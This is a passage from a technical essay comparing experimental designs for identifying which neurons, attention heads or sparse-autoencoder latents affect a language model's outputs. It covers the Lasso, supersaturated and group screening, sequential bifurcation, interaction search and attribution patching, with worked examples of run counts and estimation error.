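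The Lasso cannot fix this. A simple difference in means treats the effects of all other features as noise, so with 100 runs the standard error of a coefficient is about 0.10 whatever R is. At best, the Lasso identifies the other main effects and removes their part of the noise, which reduces the standard error to 0.02 if R is 0.05 but only to 0.08 if R is 0.64.

All this assumes that the experimenter scores every run on the same questions and cares only about those questions.

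A foldover design removes part of the interaction noise. It pairs each run with a mirror image that removes the features the first run kept and restores the ones it removed. Subtracting one score from the other cancels every pairwise interaction, because main effects change sign between the two runs and pairwise interactions do not. However, 100 runs then provide only 50 equations for the main effects. The method is also impractical when each run is meant to remove only a few features, since the mirror image of a run that removes 20 of 1,024 heads keeps only those 20.

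### Sets of neurons that can each change the answer

In his second study, Yavuz tested additivity by measuring every subset of 12 MLP neurons rather than a sample of subsets. He used questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. He replaced the values of the 12 neurons with those from a simpler question whose answer is Simba. In three small models, this made the model score the intermediate answer above the final one in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did.

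For each case, Yavuz used the effects of replacing each of 12 neurons alone to predict how replacing any of their 4,096 subsets would change the margin between the two answers. He added up the effects of the neurons in the subset and multiplied the total by a constant. These predictions explained most of the variation across subsets, with a median R² of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.84 in the three models. A main-effects model fitted to all the subsets would explain at least as much.

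The constant was between 0.78 and 0.83, so the effect of a set of neurons was typically about four-fifths of the sum of its members' separate effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold, which he set above the rounding error of the low-precision arithmetic. The rest of the shortfall presumably comes from many interactions too small to detect individually.

The way he selected neurons may have contributed to this result. He chose neurons with large measured or estimated individual effects, and he notes that this could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Ma and colleagues chose latents by how active they were, which avoids this bias, although strongly active latents are not a random sample either.

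In many cases, two sets of neurons with no members in common could each change the preferred answer. Counting only cases in which all 12 neurons together were enough to change it, this happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This result is compatible with perfect additivity, though it may look like evidence of strong interactions. For example, if the margin is 3.5 and each of the 12 neurons lowers it by 1, any four will change the answer, and there are three separate sets of four. Consistent with this, separate sets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz treats this pattern as exploratory because he chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data.

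The residual also depends on which response is measured. Suppose a network's margin on a question is the number of features left in place, out of five, minus one half. The margin is exactly additive, so its residual is zero. The answer is correct if at least one feature is left, and at a removal rate of one half, the residual for correctness is 0.84. With two features instead of five, the residual for correctness is 0.33.

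Averaging over many questions should reduce this, because different questions change from right to wrong at different points. Margins are still a better measure than a count of correct answers when an experimenter can record them. The difference in measures may also explain part of the gap between the latents and the steering directions, since Ma and colleagues measured word scores for the latents and accuracy for the directions.

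### Self-repair

Networks also contain interactions that remain whichever response is measured. *The Hydra Effect* studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the correct answer. Some late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

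To see how this affects a factorial experiment, suppose an attention layer adds 10 units to the score, and a later layer adds 7 units only when the first is missing. Removing the first layer lowers the score by 3 units, removing the later one leaves it unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 10. At a removal rate of one half, the main effects are 6.5 and 3.5, and the additivity residual is 0.18. Heredity holds here because both layers have main effects.

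*The Hydra Effect* examined whole layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that self-repair also occurs after individual heads are removed, and traced part of it to a scaling step rather than to backups. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division amplifies what is left.

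For example, let the stream be (6, 8), which has length 10, and let the score be the first coordinate divided by the length, which is 0.6. Removing a head that contributed (2, 2) leaves (4, 6), which has length 7.2, so the score falls to 0.55. It would have fallen to 0.4 if the length had stayed at 10.

Every head contributes to the length, so this step makes each head interact slightly with all the others. A method designed to find a few large interactions will miss these many small ones. In a screening experiment they add noise, as the tail of small main effects does.

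### Additivity with thousands of components

Shah and colleagues tested additive predictions on a much larger scale, in the image classifiers described earlier. Their method, COAR, predicts the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong one. They had no prior reason to expect a linear model to suit a network with many nonlinear steps, so they measured how accurate it was.

For the smaller classifier, which has 2,306 filters, the average correlation was 0.74 when 10 per cent of the filters were removed. Squaring this gives 0.55, so the additive model explained at least 55 per cent of the variance for the average image. Most of the remaining 45 per cent must come from interactions, because the network has no randomness and 50,000 runs are enough to estimate 2,306 coefficients well.

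An additivity residual near 0.45 is far above what Ma and colleagues found for 16 latents, even though both used margins or similar scores. The most obvious difference is how many parts were missing at once, about 230 filters compared with eight latents on average. The networks and units also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives reason to doubt that the residual would stay as low as 0.05 in an experiment on hundreds of features. With a residual of 0.45, detecting a feature that accounts for 1 per cent of the variance takes about 720 runs by the calculation above.

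The coefficients were still useful. Shah and colleagues used them to choose eight of the 22,720 filters in the larger classifier. Removing those eight lowered accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66 to 20 per cent but hardly changed overall accuracy. A linear model can rank components well enough to choose which to remove even if it predicts individual runs poorly, especially when the analyst averages the coefficients over many images.

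Their main experiments all used more runs than components, including 200,000 runs for 82,944 components in a third model. They also report that COAR still beats the alternatives with a half to a fifth as many runs. At a fifth, the two larger models would have had more components than runs, which is the closest this work comes to a supersaturated experiment. However, beating weak alternatives is much easier than identifying the right components.

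### Searching for the interactions

An analyst can try to estimate interactions instead of treating them as noise. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this for the words, sentences or image patches in a model's input. One example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where "never" and "fails" each sound negative but are positive together. Methods that score each word separately give both words a positive score, which doesn't show that the positive effect comes from their combination.

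SPEX assumes that only a few main effects and interactions are large, and it deliberately aliases effects in a way that it can later undo. In an example with eight switches, each word is connected to a random selection of them, and the method masks a word when an odd number of its switches are on. Trying every combination of the switches takes 2⁸ = 256 runs. Each main effect or interaction then falls into one of 256 groups, and the runs determine only the total for each group. If a group contains a single large effect, the total is a good estimate of its size but does not identify the words involved.

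To identify them, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a chosen set of words flipped from masked to visible or the reverse. An effect changes sign if it involves an odd number of the flipped words. After enough repetitions with different sets, the pattern of sign changes identifies the words involved in the effect, as an error-correcting code identifies a message. SPEX does this with three different sets of connections, so two effects that share a group in one set will probably be in different groups in another. Once SPEX identifies an effect, it subtracts it from the other groups and tries again.

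The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of words, but it is already about 20,000 for 100 words, according to *ProxySPEX*. The same formula implies about 30,000 runs for 1,024 factors. This is far fewer than the number of possible interactions, so the plan is supersaturated in the wider sense that counts interactions as effects of interest. It is also about 30 times as many runs as removing 1,024 heads one at a time. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail if the large effects are not sparse.

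*ProxySPEX* reaches similar accuracy with about a tenth of the runs by assuming heredity. It masks random sets of words and fits a series of decision trees to the outputs, then converts the trees into main effects and interactions. A tree first splits the runs on one factor and then splits each part on another. It finds an interaction easily if one of the factors also has a main effect, because a first split on that factor improves the fit. For y = 60 + 6x₁x₂, splitting on either factor alone doesn't improve the fit, so the fit gives no basis for choosing either one for the first split. In simulations with a few five-way interactions and no smaller effects, the trees performed worse.

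*ProxySPEX* also covers the groups of 96 attention heads mentioned earlier. For each of three such groups, the researchers measured accuracy on 120 history questions with 5,000 random subsets of the heads in place, then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep. On 111 other questions, the pruned networks were more accurate than those based on the Lasso at every level of pruning they tried. Including interactions therefore improved predictions on new questions.

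With 96 heads there are 4,560 pairs, so 5,000 runs were enough to estimate every main effect and pairwise interaction by ordinary least squares. Interactions accounted for more of the variance in later layers, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer. This is the opposite of the trend that Ma and colleagues found for latents. Using accuracy as the response may be part of the reason. The experiment also scaled up the remaining heads in a layer to make up for the missing ones, so each head's contribution depended on how many others in its layer were in place. This scaling creates interactions within a layer even if the network has none of its own.

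In principle, finding a few pairwise interactions should not require thousands of runs. With 1,024 heads, there are 524,800 main effects and pairwise interactions. If Wainwright's formula for the Lasso applied to all of them, finding ten active effects would take about 275 runs, compared with about 150 if all ten were known to be main effects. But the formula assumes independent columns, and the interaction columns are products of main-effect columns, so the true number may be higher.

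The count also assumes that the remaining half a million effects are negligible. Ma and colleagues found that adding all 120 pairwise interactions among 16 latents typically removed about three-quarters of the small additivity residual. For the steering directions, pairwise terms reduced the residual only from 0.64 to 0.39, and they worsened predictions on new combinations in 5 of the 14 subjects. Either interactions among three or more directions or too many small interactions to estimate from 512 runs could produce that result. A search for a few large pairs would be poorly suited to either case.

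## Other ways to spend the same number of runs

Supersaturated designs suit a process whose inner workings the experimenter can't access. With a neural network, the experimenter can also compute gradients, which show how the score would respond to a very small change in any internal value. One backward pass gives the gradients for all features at once, so estimating 400,000 effects takes little more computation than estimating ten.

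### Estimating every effect from gradients

Attribution patching uses these gradients to approximate the effects of real ablations. If a feature has the value a and the experimenter would replace it with a′, the estimated change in the score y is

(a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a,

with the gradient taken in the intact network. For an SAE latent set to zero, this is −cᵢ(dᵢ·g), where g is the gradient with respect to the activation vector.

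Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, attribution patching on 100 short prompts takes about as much compute as four ablation runs on those prompts. By Wainwright's threshold, the Lasso needs 136 runs to find even five active latents in Gemma-2-2B. Attribution patching also needs no sparsity and involves no aliasing, because it estimates the effect of removing one feature at a time from an otherwise intact network.

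The estimate is exact only if the score changes in a straight line between a and a′. Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which it can be far too small. One is saturation, which occurs because an attention head converts match scores into weights between 0 and 1, and the conversion is nearly flat at both ends. With two positions, the weight on one of them is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is its match score minus the other's. Suppose z is 6 in the intact network and −6 after the replacement. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the slope at z = 6 is only 0.0025, so the estimated fall is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

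The other source of error is cancellation. Suppose a feature raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues deal with saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the later steps. To reduce cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

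The accuracy of gradient estimates depends a good deal on the type of feature. For the connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an R² of only 0.27 between estimated and real effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested the estimates for attention heads on a task where the model has to name the right one of two people. In Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates put a random pair of the 1,024 heads in the correct order about 70 per cent of the time. In GPT-2, the head with the seventh largest real effect ranked 27th by estimated effect, because its estimate was less than a quarter of its real effect.

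Zhang and Wang add a correction based on second derivatives. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error for the most important components from 20 to 8 per cent of the range of true effects on the naming task, but only from 53 to 51 per cent on a test of factual recall. The correction takes one forward and two backward passes for each head. Removing the head and rerunning the network takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer, so the correction doesn't seem worth using for whole heads.

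The estimates are much better for SAE latents, probably because removing one latent changes the activation less than replacing a head's output does. Zhang and Wang found a correlation above 0.999 between the estimated and real effects of about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2. Guo and colleagues removed single latents in four combinations of model and SAE. When a removal changed the score, the gradient had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Predictions based on how a latent's activity varied with the answer were right in only 17 to 35 per cent, partly because many were predictions of no change.

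The tested latents came from one layer per model, and a discovery method had already picked them out, so the figures may not hold for every latent. Still, the figures support the earlier suggestion to use gradients to get the signs for the designs of Stallrich and colleagues.

The reliability of the estimates also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and real effects in two robot-control models. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. So an experimenter has to check some of the estimates with real ablations before relying on the rest.

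In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) studied how best to do this. On each prompt, they made 256 real interventions per layer, some on a sample of neurons from across the whole range of estimated effects and the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. They then added the median error in the sample to every unchecked estimate. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26 per cent less error than using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in a layer after checking fewer than 2 per cent of its 14,336 neurons.

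The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the errors of the neurons with the largest estimates to correct the others, the total error rose in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on earlier prompts can also increase the error. For average effects over many prompts, these corrections cut the error by 75 to 79 per cent on factual recall but raised it by 52 per cent for one model on the naming task.

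Kramár and colleagues came closest to comparing gradients directly with random removal. They found that attribution patching, which uses gradients, was better at finding the most important features than an alternative that replaces random sets of features. They measured scores for the next word, which suit gradients well. For such scores, an experimenter should start with gradients and use the runs to check the largest estimates. That leaves much less reason to use supersaturated designs on latents, where they could otherwise save the most runs.

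### Scores that have no useful gradient

For accuracy on math problems such as those in GSM8K, the gradient with respect to an activation is usually zero. The model writes out a solution one token at a time, and a very small change in an activation usually leaves every token the same, so accuracy doesn't change either. A larger change may alter one word early on, which then changes the rest of the solution.

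Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the log-probability of a fixed correct answer, which changes smoothly. This works well when the answer is a word or two. For a math problem, the experimenter could measure the log-probability of one written solution, but an ablation might make that wording less likely even if the model can still solve the problem with different wording.

Random removal needs only a number from each run, so it works on long generated answers without modification. Bair and colleagues used it this way on GSM8K. Random removal can also find backup features, whose gradient in the intact network may be close to zero. The case for a supersaturated design is strongest in these two situations, but it still has to be compared with other ways of choosing what to remove.

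### Testing features in groups

Group screening began with pooled blood samples, which let doctors test many people for a disease at once. For a network with 1,024 features, five of them active, the experimenter could form 64 groups of 16 and remove one group per run. At most five groups contain an active feature, so the experimenter would then remove the features in those groups, at most 80, one at a time. Including one run of the intact network, this takes at most 145 runs.

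Sequential bifurcation takes fewer runs because it splits only the groups of features with large enough effects. The experimenter puts the features in a fixed order and measures y(m), the score with the first m removed. The first two runs give y(0) and y(1,024), and their difference is the combined effect of all the features. A third run gives y(512), which splits that effect into y(0) − y(512) for the first half and y(512) − y(1,024) for the second. The experimenter drops any half whose effect is below a threshold and splits the others again. Each split takes one run. With five active features, there are at most 1, 2 and 4 groups to split in the first three rounds and 5 in each of the next seven, for a total of at most 42 splits, or 44 runs including the first two.

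In a network, y(512) is the score with half the features removed, which will often be zero. A safer version starts with 32 groups of 32 features and removes only the group being tested. This takes 33 runs, including one of the intact network. Splitting five of the groups then takes up to five runs each, for a total of at most 58.

| Method | Runs for 1,024 features, 5 active |
|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 1,025 |
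| Group screening, groups of 16 | 145 |
| Lasso, by Wainwright's threshold | 75 |
| Sequential bifurcation, starting from groups of 32 | 58 |
| Sequential bifurcation, starting from one group | 44 |

The group methods assume that noise is small and that all active effects have the same sign. Suppose removing feature A lowers the score by 12 points and removing feature B raises it by 12. If they are in the same group, removing the group changes nothing, and the experimenter discards both. In random groups of 32 features, any given pair has a 3 per cent chance of sharing a group, but with five active features the chance that at least two share one is 27 per cent. Sequential bifurcation that starts from a single group puts all five together.

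Woods and Lewis note that the risk can be small when few factors are active, and they advise estimating it by simulation. They also describe a method that redraws the groups at random several times and selects the factors that repeatedly fall into active groups. The experimenter can also reduce the risk by using gradients to predict the sign of each feature's effect and grouping features with the same predicted sign.

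Backups cause a different error. Suppose removing a group loses 10 points because the group contains both a feature and its backup, and the first split separates them. Removing one half then loses nothing, so subtraction attributes all 10 points to the other half. This repeats at every later split, so the search ends at whichever feature comes last in the order, even if that feature does nothing. Removing each half in its own run, instead of subtracting, raises the total from 58 to at most 83 runs, but it also shows that neither half matters alone, which is a sign of backups.

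Many small effects are a harder problem for group methods. In the earlier example where removing any head lowers the score by half a point, removing 32 heads lowers it by 16 points if the effects add up. Every group then looks active, and the search saves no runs. With 300 random runs and unlimited questions, the same small effects add a standard error of only 0.9 points to each estimate. Group methods therefore work best when most features have almost no effect, while random removal tolerates more small effects.

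### Screening in several rounds

Han and colleagues proposed a supersaturated method in September 2026 that also uses early results to choose later runs. Each round has four steps:

1. Add new runs, between about a third and two-thirds as many as there are undecided factors. A computer search chooses them so that the correlations between columns are small and positive.
2. Fit the Lasso to all the runs so far and rank the undecided factors by the size of their coefficients.
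3. Accept the factors above the largest gap in the ranking.
4. Discard a share of the factors at the bottom, including any tied at zero.

After the first round, the process stops when a round accepts no new factor. In one example with 80 factors, five of them active, the first round used 40 runs, accepted two active factors and discarded 64 inactive ones. Two more rounds added nine runs, accepted the other three active factors and discarded the remaining inactive ones.

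The results were usually less clean than this. The next table compares the method with a single-round Lasso that used the same number of runs. Each case had five active factors.

| Factors and size of effects | Inactive factors selected, several rounds | Inactive factors selected, one round | Active factors missed, several rounds | Active factors missed, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, strong | 2.2% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 2.6% |
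| 80, weak | 4.1% | 16.4% | 42.5% | 24.9% |
| 200, strong | 1.0% | 10.3% | 8.5% | 1.0% |
| 200, weak | 2.0% | 9.1% | 36.7% | 20.9% |

Using several rounds greatly reduces false positives but misses more active factors. Han and colleagues have good reason to accept this because their next step fits a model with curves and interactions, where each extra factor requires many more runs. In a network, checking an extra candidate takes only one run. With 200 factors and strong effects, one version of their method used about 106 runs and selected six factors, while the single-round Lasso selected 25. Checking the Lasso's 19 additional candidates would take 19 runs, which is worthwhile because the Lasso missed only about 1 per cent of the active factors, compared with 8.5 per cent for the multi-round method.

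Neither method finds weak factors reliably. Han and colleagues also tested a model of groundwater flow, adding 72 dummy factors to its eight real ones. Their method selected four of the real factors in at least 90 per cent of trials and a fifth in 43 per cent. It selected the other three no more often than the dummies, and the single-round Lasso didn't distinguish those three from the dummies either.

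The number of runs also grows in proportion to the number of factors. Even at the lowest rate that Han and colleagues tested, the first round would take 359 runs for 1,024 heads and about 149,000 for the latents of Gemma-2-2B. Adapting the method to networks would require a different rule for the size of the first round. Later rounds would also leave the discarded features in place, so fewer features would be missing at once and the estimated effects would move closer to those in the intact network. Fitting one regression to all the rounds would mix different effects.

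### Screening first, then checking

Checking a candidate takes so few runs that it is sensible to use a lenient screen and then test everything it selects. The following example uses illustrative numbers for a plan with 1,024 heads and a benchmark with long answers.

The screen uses 300 runs with the same 100 questions. In each run, each head has a 1/32 chance of being removed, except any universal heads, which stay in place. The experimenter fits the Lasso to 250 of the runs and uses it to predict the scores in the other 50. If the predictions correlate with the actual scores at less than about 0.3, they are hardly distinguishable from chance, and the resulting list of heads is not worth pursuing. Otherwise, the experimenter refits the Lasso to all 300 runs and takes the 20 heads whose removal appears to do the most damage. If a smooth score is available, gradients can replace this screen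 or add candidates to its list.

The second stage uses 500 fresh questions, the same ones for every run:

1. Run the intact network once.
2. Remove each of the 20 heads alone.
3. Remove all 20 together, once with zeros and once with their values from other questions.
4. Remove all 20 again, restoring a different one each time.
5. Remove 19 random sets of 20 heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the list.

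This takes 62 runs. The two stages together require 61,000 answers, compared with 102,500 for removing every head once on 100 questions without checking any of the results.

The single removals catch most false positives. If removing a head changes the result on a tenth of the questions, the standard error of its effect is at most 1.4 points. Confirming only heads whose removal lowers the score by at least 4 points then keeps the chance of confirming one or more inactive heads at about 5 per cent. Measuring the effects on fresh questions also corrects the screen's exaggerated effect sizes.

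A head that fails this test may still be a backup, because the screen measured its effect with other heads missing. If restoring it after removing the whole list recovers some of the score, it can do part of the task without the others. These runs also show how much of the list the effect depends on. For the Lion King question that Yavuz studied, replacing the values of four of the 12 selected neurons was enough to change Qwen3-1.7B's answer.

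The random sets show how much damage to expect from removing 20 heads chosen at random. If removing the listed heads does more damage than removing each of the 19 random sets, a random list would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Yavuz describes a demonstration by the company Goodfire that used a similar control. Removing 18 selected neurons from Qwen3-32B lowered the probability of the correct answer, Scar, to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. But a random control can't show whether the features carry anything specific to the question. Yavuz's 12 neurons for capital cities passed the random control but failed the test with swapped values, so the procedure includes both tests.

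None of these runs can recover a head that the screen missed, so Woods and Lewis recommend a first stage that tolerates more false positives. Kramár and colleagues replace random sets of unselected features to bound the size of any missed effect. Here, the experimenter could divide the remaining 1,004 heads into 32 groups and remove one group per run. If no removal does much damage, the screen is unlikely to have missed a head with a large effect on the intact network. A missed head could still go undetected if its effect is small, another head in its group cancels that effect, or its backup is in a different group.
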